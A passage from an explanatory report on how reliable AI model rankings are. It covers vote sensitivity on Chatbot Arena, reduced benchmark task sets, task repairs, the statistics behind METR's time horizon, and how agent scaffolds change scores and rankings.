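In other cases, a benchmark's label is misleading. In BBQ, a well-known bias test, a model may be told only that Maria and John often go to the gym, and then be asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were more similar to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for their new commercial models.

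How a benchmark is scored also mattered. Benchmarks in which an AI judge grades free-text answers produced similar rankings, even if they were meant to test different things. In a statistical model that included both factors, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

### How two votes changed the top of Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, each vote is in effect one task, written and graded by a visitor. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a historical set of 57,477 votes, removing two moved first place from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview, another version of the same model. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

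The leaderboard uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model i a rating θᵢ (theta) so that:

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

The software picks the ratings that best fit all the votes. Each vote pulls on a rating roughly in proportion to how surprising the result is. A loss pulls with a strength of 0.5 if the ratings gave the model a 50% chance of winning, and 0.95 if they gave it a 95% chance. Both removed votes were upsets, with GPT-4-1106-preview losing to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

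Huang and colleagues estimated each vote's influence with a fast approximation, because trying every combination of votes would take too long. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings exactly, so the change of leader is certain.

This is a worst-case result, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the winner. The finding does show that the two models were practically tied, so their order carried almost no information. The same is true of close races outside AI. For example, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in an NBA rating.

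MT-Bench's ranking was much harder to change. Its human votes came from experts judging answers to 80 carefully designed questions, and Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of the 3,355 votes before Claude-v1 replaced GPT-4 at the top. They suggest better questions and annotators may be the reason. But MT-Bench compared only six models, and the researchers also find that rankings are more fragile when ratings are close together, so the gap at the top may explain the result as much as the quality of the votes does.

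### When part of a benchmark gives the same order

Other studies found that rankings change little when many tasks are removed from a benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* removed 44% to 70% of the tasks from seven agent benchmarks by keeping only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. The rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.94, and the lowest was 0.87.

Tasks of medium difficulty work best because they separate agents most clearly. In the usual statistical model of test questions, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving it. This product is 0.25 at p = 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails does not affect the ranking. Choosing only the hardest tasks reduced the average correlation to 0.64.

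Random selection was riskier. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web browsing, random sets of about 86 of the 300 tasks gave correlations from 0.54 to 0.96, while random sets of 39 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 gave correlations from 0.96 to 0.99. The choice of tasks matters more on Online Mind2Web because success on one task is barely related to success on another. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.03, compared with 0.30 on Terminal-Bench.

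Selecting tasks this way requires results from at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and it failed on SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks were of medium difficulty. The smaller set also preserved the agents' order much better than their scores. In tests on agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, the ranking stayed reliable, but the predicted scores were often far from the actual scores.

Smaller studies of other kinds of model had similar results. *cua-speedrun* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. Fifty tasks selected from the OSWorld benchmark gave almost the same ranking as the full set, with correlations of 0.975 and 0.983 for two ways of scoring, even though the agent under test played no part in the selection. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested how well models detect harmful content, using seven benchmarks. About 100 items from each benchmark reproduced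 the ranking almost perfectly, with a correlation of at least 0.99. However, the models' overall scores were far apart, ranging from 44% to 82% with no two closer than 3 points.

*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families on 15 benchmarks, then kept 35% of the questions, favouring those on which larger models beat smaller ones from the same family. It measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ (tau), where (τ + 1)/2 is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order. Rankings from the reduced benchmarks agreed with those from the full ones at τ = 0.93, or about 96% of pairs. But rankings from repeated draws of the smaller sets agreed with each other at only τ = 0.69, or about 85% of pairs.

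### Repairing defects in Terminal-Bench 2.0

A benchmark's tasks can also change because someone repairs them. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automatic checks and an AI judge, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. The defects included instructions that specified too much, graders that specified too little, and reliance on outside software that could change after the benchmark's release. They published the repaired tasks as Terminal-Bench 2.1 and compared 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the agents' ranking changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the versions.

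A defect that hurts every agent equally lowers all the scores without changing the order. If all 28 tasks had been impossible, no agent could have scored above 69%, and the gaps between agents would have shrunk by about a third, but the best agent on the other tasks would still have come first. The old scores were poor estimates of what the agents could do, even though they ranked them fairly well.

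A correlation of 0.958 still leaves room for changes that a reader would notice. If d is the number of places an agent moves and n is the number of agents, Spearman's correlation (without ties) is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / ( n(n² − 1) )

For 19 agents, a rank correlation of 0.958 corresponds to a sum of squared rank differences of about 48, so an agent typically moved by one or two places. If only the top two agents had swapped places, the correlation would have been 0.998. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't show that the winner stayed the same.

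### Distant models keep their order, close rivals don't

The studies that found stable rankings and those that found unstable ones mostly agree once we account for the gap in performance between the models. Suppose two models get different results on 40% of tasks, with one succeeding where the other fails, and an evaluator draws 100 tasks at random. The table uses the normal approximation, ignoring ties, to estimate how often the better model scores higher.

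| True gap | Better model ahead on 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| 30 points | more than 99.9% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 1 | 56% |

On a leaderboard with scores from 20% to 80%, many pairs of models are far apart. These pairs keep their order under almost any reasonable selection of tasks, and they largely determine the rank correlation. Most readers care about the order of the top few models, but those models are often only a point or two apart, so their order is close to random.

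In results from Qian and colleagues, Qwen3-32B led on the full benchmarks with an average of 69.1%, followed by three models at 64.3%, 63.4% and 63.1%, and a fifth at 56.9%. On the reduced benchmarks, the first and fifth models kept their places, but the three in between all changed theirs. Qwen3-8B dropped from second to fourth.

A large gap between two models also protects their ranking against a change in the mix of tasks. In the example at the start of this section, A's lead varies from +10 to −15 points depending on the kind of work. If A scored 20 points higher on every kind of work, its lead would range from +30 to +5, and no mix could put B ahead. This helps explain why capability benchmarks agreed so well in the study by Desai and colleagues. Their open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a very large model usually beats a very small one at both reasoning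 and knowledge. The agreement is much weaker evidence that benchmarks would rank two leading models of the same generation in the same order.

*SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with almost equal scores on four old benchmarks that strong models have nearly solved. For each benchmark, an AI judge compared the answers of eight such models in pairs. The model with the highest original score never came first in these comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, models with higher original scores tended to rank lower (a correlation of −0.57).

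The researchers also built a cheaper tournament version of the judging, and about half the tasks were enough to recover its ranking, with an average correlation of at least 0.95. So a finer measure can put near-tied models in a repeatable order. But that order doesn't correct the original ranking, because it reflects the judge's opinion of the answers, including qualities that the original test didn't measure.

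For someone who wants to know which model is better across many kinds of work, more tasks of one kind are a poor remedy. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from the Princeton leaderboard and split the error in a model's relative standing into parts. With B benchmarks and N tasks in total, the error has roughly this form:

error variance = scaffold part + (benchmark part)/B + (task part)/N

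The middle term, the benchmark part, measures how much a model's advantage differs from one benchmark to another. Adding tasks to the same benchmarks shrinks only the last term, much as adding questions about the same passage does little to make a reading test more reliable. Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks also shrinks the middle term.

The researchers expressed the result as reliability, the share of variation in model scores that reflects lasting differences between models. They projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Only 14 tasks per benchmark would be enough for a reliability of about 0.71, and running them would cost about $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. These figures depend on the nine benchmarks being a fair sample of the work in question.

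Hardy and colleagues checked their pooled estimates against four benchmarks they had not used. The pooled estimates put 89% of model pairs in the same order as those benchmarks (average τ of 0.79), compared with 73% for a plain average of the nine scores (τ of 0.46). Three of the four checks included only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even in the pooled analysis, many neighbouring models were almost as likely to belong in the opposite order.

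### METR's time horizon: too few hard tasks

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, has a different problem with its task set, because most of the tasks are now too easy for models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

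To estimate task lengths, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, which predicts success from task length. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve can be written as:

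probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The predicted success rate is 50% at t = h, and β (beta) sets how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon (h) of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.8. The curve then predicts success on about 69% of one-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks.

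The 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 75 to 350 minutes, an almost fivefold range. Most of this uncertainty came from the choice of tasks. METR estimates the interval by resampling the task set, so it reflects how much the horizon estimate would change with other tasks of the same kind.

The horizon depends largely on the long tasks near the model's limit, and there are few of them. Critics of the measure have pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 shortest tasks in the current suite of 228. By the p(1 − p) rule, those 82 tasks give about as much information as six tasks that the model solves half the time.

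The critics also argued that the intervals are too wide to separate models that plainly differ, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months apart. They asked METR to try commercial scaffolds, which it had already done. A second critic, who admitted to not being a statistician, questioned in *How to game the METR plot* whether a logistic curve fits the data and called for more measurements.

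METR has replied to the complaint about wide intervals that the models share much of the error. It had already noted in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report that errors in different measurements are highly correlated because the measurements use the same tasks. If the sample contains unusually easy long tasks, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the comparison between models changes little. Paired comparisons of scores are more precise for the same reason.

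The strength of the correlation determines how much the reply helps. The table shows how many times longer one model's horizon must be than the other's for the difference to be statistically significant, assuming both models have intervals as wide, in relative terms, as that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Correlation between the errors | Smallest significant ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 |
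| 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.98 | 1.2 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the measure could easily distinguish two models if one had twice the horizon of the other. It still couldn't distinguish GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from GPT-5, because the newer model's horizon was only 1.18 times GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. That would require a correlation of about 0.98. METR's reply is therefore convincing for models whose horizons are far apart, but not for two successive releases.

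The shared error also doesn't cancel when someone uses the horizon as an absolute number, so the full width of the interval matters. In the same report, for example, METR extrapolated OpenAI's progress six months ahead and compared the result with a level of about 20 hours that it still considered low-risk.

Defective tasks had a similar effect here as in Terminal-Bench. When METR left out seven problematic tasks, the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's rose by about as much, so the comparison between them hardly changed. METR warned that it had looked for defects only in failed runs, which biases the corrected figure upwards.

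The long-run trend has been robust to the change of tasks so far. When METR (2026) announced its larger task suite in January, it compared the trend lines from the old and new tasks, using the old estimates for the earliest models. Both gave a doubling time of 196 days. Horizons have grown so much over several years that a twofold error has little effect on the trend, but it can easily change the order of two current models.

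At the top of the scale, the measure now depends more on how the analyst handles the data. In a March note, METR (2026) described correcting a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, so the mistake could distort comparisons between old and new models.

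The remedy is longer tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that most tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, and that it had to build much longer ones. Building them is slow because someone has to design a self-contained task that lasts days and then find skilled people to complete it.

METR's last logged update to its results page, on 8 May 2026, added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The time horizon therefore can't currently show which of two models is better if both are above 16 hours. The page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a measurement, and its log has no entry for later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

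## How the scaffold changes a model's score and sometimes the ranking

Two evaluators can give the same model the same tasks and get very different scores if they use different scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by more than 30 points in some experiments, but in others researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of a new scaffold from the variation between runs with the old one.

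### One repair task from start to finish

An agent working on SWE-bench Verified may have to fix a bug in Django, the web framework. The scaffold first gives it instructions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about Epoch's own evaluation, describes a prompt with the bug report, the repository, the available tools, the token budget and an instruction not to change the tests. The fix must pass the project's own tests, and a sensible one that renames a method would fail them.

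Small differences in a scaffold's instructions can end a run before the model does any work. In *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, Zarzycki (2026) ran four small open models through five scaffolds on 413 repair tasks. One task was a feature request phrased as a question. In OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold, gpt-oss-20b replied with advice on using the software, and the run ended. The SWE-agent scaffold, by contrast, adds an explicit instruction to change the code.

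Next, the model proposes an action and the scaffold carries it out. Epoch AI's scaffold offers a command line, a file editor and a tool for applying patches (lists of changes to files). The much simpler mini-SWE-agent accepts only a single shell command, which the model must write in the visible part of its reply. Sometimes gpt-oss-20b reasoned without writing a visible reply, so nothing ran. It solved 2 of the 413 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, 59 in SWE-agent and 66 in Codex CLI.

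The model remembers nothing between steps. Before each step, the scaffold assembles a text from the task, the earlier commands and their output. This text has to fit in the context window, which is the most text the model can read at once. If every step adds a tokens and the scaffold sends the whole history each time, n steps send this many tokens in total:

a × (1 + 2 + … + n) = a × n(n + 1) / 2

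If the scaffold resends the full history at every step, a run of 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens sends about 5 million tokens in total, and the last step needs a context window of at least 100,000 tokens.

Some scaffolds save space by shortening the history. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) traces a Django run in a scaffold that does this once the text fills half the context window. The scaffold keeps the four newest tool results whole and cuts older ones to their beginning and end. In this run, it began shortening results at turn 60 and cut one from 26,684 characters to 512.

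Scaffolds also differ in how they handle mistakes. At turn 32 of the same run, the scaffold used a fixed rule to detect that the model had repeated an earlier command without having edited any code, and told it to change its approach. In Zarzycki's runs, Codex CLI caused a mistake by instructing models to use a patch tool that it didn't offer. After the same refusal of a call to this tool, gpt-oss-20b called it again in 91.5% of runs and Qwen3-Coder-30B in 7.7%. Within three further calls to the model, Qwen had made an edit by other means in 56.5% of runs and gpt-oss-20b in 24.4%, though gpt-oss-20b had caught up by the end of the runs.

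Finally, the rules for ending a run differ. SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent wait for the model to submit its work. Codex CLI and OpenCode, another open scaffold, can end the run at the first reply without a tool call, so a model that pauses to explain its plan may be cut off before carrying it out. Epoch AI makes the model submit whatever it has once it exceeds 2 million new tokens or 20 million tokens re-read from a cache.

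*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) varied three of these parts separately, in 176 matched settings. Context management let runs go on longer without changing the agents' behaviour much. Planning changed where runs stopped, and the choice of actions changed how much code the model wrote at a time.

### When a scaffold helps one model more than another

A scaffold can change every model's score without changing the ranking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the Princeton leaderboard on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower in the general-purpose scaffold, so Sonnet 4.5 led by 22 points with both scaffolds.

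An interaction is the case where a change of scaffold helps one model more than another. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that can search the web, read files and run code. Two of the models changed places on the 86 harder questions (Level 2), with three attempts at each:

| Scaffold | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Leader |
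|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 69.4% | 76.4% | GPT-5.5 by 7.0 points |
| Planner-then-executor | 86.0% | 82.2% | Gemini by 3.9 |
| Gain | +16.7 points | +5.8 points | |

In ReAct, the model takes one action, sees the result and chooses the next. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, it first writes a plan without using any tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Both models did better with a plan, but Gemini gained 10.9 points more, which is the size of the interaction between model and scaffold. The ranking flipped because this extra gain was larger than the 7.0 points by which Gemini had trailed under ReAct.

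The comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect, because the ReAct agents had a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Starace's third scaffold, in which the model plans, acts and then rates its own answer, had the same tools as planner-then-executor. GPT-5.5 led with it too, by 77.9% to 75.2%. But leads of 3 or 4 points on 86 questions could be due to chance. Starace's test across all five models shows that scaffold effects differ between models (p < 0.0001), which is stronger evidence than the change of leader in this one pair.

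Zarzycki found stronger evidence of a reversal on 411 repair tasks. Nemotron-Nano-3-30B beat Qwen3-Coder-30B by 88 solved tasks to 62 in mini-SWE-agent, but Qwen won by 101 to 79 in SWE-agent. Nemotron's lead would be statistically significant even in the worst case, where the two models never solved the same task (p = 0.04). Across three models and four scaffolds, the scaffold's effect differed between models by far more than chance would explain, and the difference remained when Zarzycki left out the three model-scaffold combinations with severe interface problems.

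Two gains in score can be equal in percentage points but different in the share of failures removed. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether the ranking has reversed.

### Experiments with large effects

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that the scaffold alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its own scaffold and retested key models. Their scores rose significantly, and Epoch AI now leaves the older results out of its default graph. The upgrade also changed the computer environments and raised the token limits, so the scaffold may not account for the whole rise.

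Zhang and colleagues report a similar difference on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The six leading models were only 4.9 points apart in the standard scaffold, so running one of them in Claude Code could have changed the ranking.

They also report that adding a search subagent, a helper that looks through the code for the main agent, reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark. They present this as an interaction, but the subagent added between 2.1 and 2.2 points to each model. Such similar gains could reverse the order only if the models were about 0.1 points apart, or if the comparison gave the subagent to only one of them. Either way, the reversal is weak evidence that the subagent suits one model better. These SWE-bench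 Pro figures come second-hand from a page by Morph, a software vendor.

The Princeton team's results on CORE-Bench are a clearer case. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* compares four Claude models in the team's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, and in Claude Code:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
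| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 went from first place to last. Its score fell by almost 10 points, which is only about four of the 45 tasks and could be luck, but Opus 4.5 gained 36 points, or about 16 tasks.

The team then checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand on eight tasks with grading errors and accepted all of them. It also removed one task because a dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score from 78% to 95%. The team hand-checked only Opus 4.5's answers, so the 95% isn't comparable with the other scores in the table.

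On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5 scored 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex CLI, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design. These scores are leaderboard entries rather than results from a controlled experiment.

### Experiments with small effects

In February 2026, METR tested whether commercial products such as Claude Code do much better than the plain scaffolds that evaluators write, as many people expect. It measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop, and of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own scaffold. In Triframe, copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them before the best one runs.

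METR then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe was probably a little better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

METR also looked for faults that could have held the products back. It rescored some correct answers that the grader had rejected because of spaces or line breaks. It raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. The transcripts suggest that the products had no advantage partly because their makers designed them for use with a person. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often finished by offering further help, although there was no user.

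Time horizons have wide confidence intervals, so these results don't rule out a moderate effect. METR also mentions preliminary measurements in which Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, which tentatively suggests that the better scaffold depends on the model.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared three open scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks:

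| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task (Qwen, MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 and 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 and 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 and 1,547,000 |

For each model, the scaffolds' pass rates were within 8 points of each other. The largest gap, 8 points between Goose and OpenCode on MiniMax, had a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points. Pass rates calculated from the paper's breakdown of failures differ slightly from these, by up to two tasks. Token use varied far more, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Some of that ratio may reflect how each scaffold counts tokens, but the choice of scaffold clearly affects the cost of a large evaluation.

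Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt, including a shared set of working instructions. System prompts are one of the main ways scaffolds differ, so the score gaps in this study may be smaller than those between the products as shipped.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) is the best-controlled comparison. It tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated runs with nothing changed to measure how much scores vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the result on 13% of tasks in the median case, the same share as repeating a run with nothing changed. Changing the model altered the result on 26%.

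They tested four of the models on most of the remaining tasks as well. These are the results of the first runs:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7% | 82.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 71.5% | 66.6% |

The four models rank in the same order in every column. The 90% interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the 12 comparisons between two scaffolds on the same model. Averaged over the models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

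The largest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which lost 8 to 9 points in OpenCode. Liu and Han trace this to a limit on the length of a single reply. When the limit cut a reply short, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode didn't. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended this way, and 33 failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This supports the explanation, but the increase wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08).

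Changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models with similar scores. On the 45 hardest tasks, HY4-Preview solved 26 and 24 in two runs with mini-SWE-agent, ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 21 and 20. With OpenCode, DeepSeek was ahead, solving 27 in both runs, while HY4-Preview solved 21 and 24. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in every scaffold, solving at least 36 tasks in each.

Starace cites Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* as further evidence for stable rankings, but its finding is about reduced task sets. These still ranked agents well when their scaffolds were unfamiliar, with a correlation of 0.92 for the best selection method and about 10% of pairs in the wrong order.

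But each agent in that study kept its own scaffold in both rankings, so the result doesn't show that model A would still beat model B if both used a different scaffold.

### How much is chance

Small samples can exaggerate scaffold effects or hide them. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a single pair of runs would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time. Even with 445 tasks, a single run can be misleading. In their first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, OpenCode led by 3.4 points, which was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the average difference over both runs was not significant.

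Chance may also explain the reversals in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks, twice in each of three scaffolds, and compared the order of each pair of models between each pair of scaffolds. The order reversed in six of the nine comparisons. Six is the maximum, because each pair of models has only two possible orders, so at least two of the three scaffolds must give the same one. Random rankings would produce six reversals 47% of the time. The gaps between models were also small, from 0.5 to 5 points.

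The scaffold effects in that experiment were larger, between 8.5 and 13 points for each model. Zhang and colleagues calculate that scaffolds caused 7.8 times as much variance as models did, and conclude that the scaffold often matters more than the model. But that ratio depends heavily on the design, because they chose three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, and their weakest scaffold had no retries, checks or context compression. In *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark that Liu and Han cite, scores differed by up to 4.9 points across five scaffolds using the same model, and by up to 16.8 points across 12 models using the same scaffold.

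Luck can't explain some large effects. For example, in the ten-run experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher in one scaffold than in another.

### Tight context and small budgets

Lewis directly tested whether a scaffold matters more when the context window is small. The test ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two versions of a scaffold. One version kept the whole history and stopped when the window was full. The other shortened old results, interrupted repetition and prevented some common command errors.

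| Context window | Solved with the whole history | Solved with the managed history | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 | < 0.0001 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 0.06 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 1 |

Managing the history raised the number of solved tasks by two thirds in the smallest context window and made no difference in the largest. In the smallest window, Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53 and Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, which shrank the gap between them from 10 tasks to one. The choice of scaffold therefore determined whether the two models looked clearly different or nearly tied.

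Lewis made only one attempt per task in each version and changed several features at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each feature contributed. But it does explain why studies with ample context often find that the scaffold makes little difference. A context window of 20,480 tokens is tiny for a current frontier model, and extra tokens didn't help Claude Code in METR's test.

Even when the context window is tight, a scaffold's lower score may not be due to running out of space. With Qwen3.8-27B on Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks, mini-SWE-agent overflowed the window in 11 runs, while the scaffolds that compress the history each did so in at most one. But most of the overflows came on tasks that the model also failed in the other scaffolds.

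### Weaker models

Epoch AI says that scaffolds have a particularly large effect on weaker models. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports the same pattern on another benchmark, Harness-Bench. Starace predicted this pattern before running the GAIA experiment but concluded that the results contradicted it, because Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between scaffolds on the harder questions.

That conclusion depends heavily on the ReAct scaffold, which had different tools from the other two. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the harder questions, first for all three scaffolds and then for only the two with identical tools. The two-scaffold figures are calculated from Starace's counts. The table excludes runs spoiled by a software fault.

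| Model | Gap, all three scaffolds | Gap, two scaffolds with the same tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 4 |

With the same tools, the weakest Claude model was by far the most sensitive to the scaffold, and the strongest hardly changed. The prediction therefore looks more accurate than Starace's summary suggests, at least for Claude models. Gemini is an exception, since it was one of the strongest models in the study and still had an 11-point gap.

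Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode turned off, which may have made a scaffold's planning step more valuable. Liu and Han saw a similar interaction between reasoning and scaffold with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they turned off its reasoning, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode.

Strong models' scores seem to change little between scaffolds partly because the tasks are easy for them. A model that solves 95% of a benchmark can gain at most 5 points from a better scaffold. The choice of scaffold may affect the same model's score more on tasks that it often fails.

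### Models trained with a particular scaffold

A model trained on records of work done in one scaffold may learn habits that fail in others. *DCAS* (2026) used SWE-bench Verified to test four open models trained this way, running each in four scaffolds. Each did worse in at least one scaffold it hadn't trained on, and the losses reached 29 points, according to Liu and Han. Their base models varied less between scaffolds, so the training is the likely cause.

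Varied training may keep a model's score from changing with the scaffold. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its model's abilities carry over well to eight setups from six families of scaffold, and credits the variety of tools and formats in the training data. Liu and Han's results partly support this. On the larger task set, the model's scores in three scaffolds differed by less than 2 points over two runs, but on the 45 hardest tasks it scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

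Commercial models may also work best in their own developers' scaffolds. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a study that found this pattern. The Princeton team suggests that it could explain Opus 4.5's jump on CORE-Bench, since Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code. If so, the choice between one common scaffold and each developer's own is also a question of fairness.

Other results don't fit the idea that Claude models generally do better in Claude Code. Opus 4.5 did no better there than in METR's ReAct loop. Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code's lead of about 2 points was not significant after correction.

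The Princeton team also suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped earlier models, may hinder more capable ones. This explanation fits the results better because it could account for Opus 4.5 gaining 36 points when CORE-Agent was replaced but nothing when METR's simpler loop was replaced, although the two evaluations also used different tasks.

A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can change a score even more. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that links the scaffold to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a complete one. An evaluator who saw only the lower score could easily have blamed the model.

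## One setup for all models, or the best setup for each

Two evaluators who use different scaffolds and name different winners can both be right, because they may have answered different questions. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on one benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold, the result compares the models in that scaffold. If each ran in a scaffold optimised for it, the result compares two complete systems, and the four-point gap may come from the scaffolds.

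In Starace's results on the harder GAIA questions, GPT-5.5 led when all models used the ReAct scaffold, but Gemini 3.1 Pro led when each model used its best scaffold, which was planner-then-executor for these two models.

### The case for a common scaffold

Running every model in the same scaffold makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested 14 models in one scaffold with no model-specific prompts, rules or retries. It avoided commercial products such as Claude Code because their tools and retry rules differ, and because nobody can reproduce an old score once the vendor updates the product.

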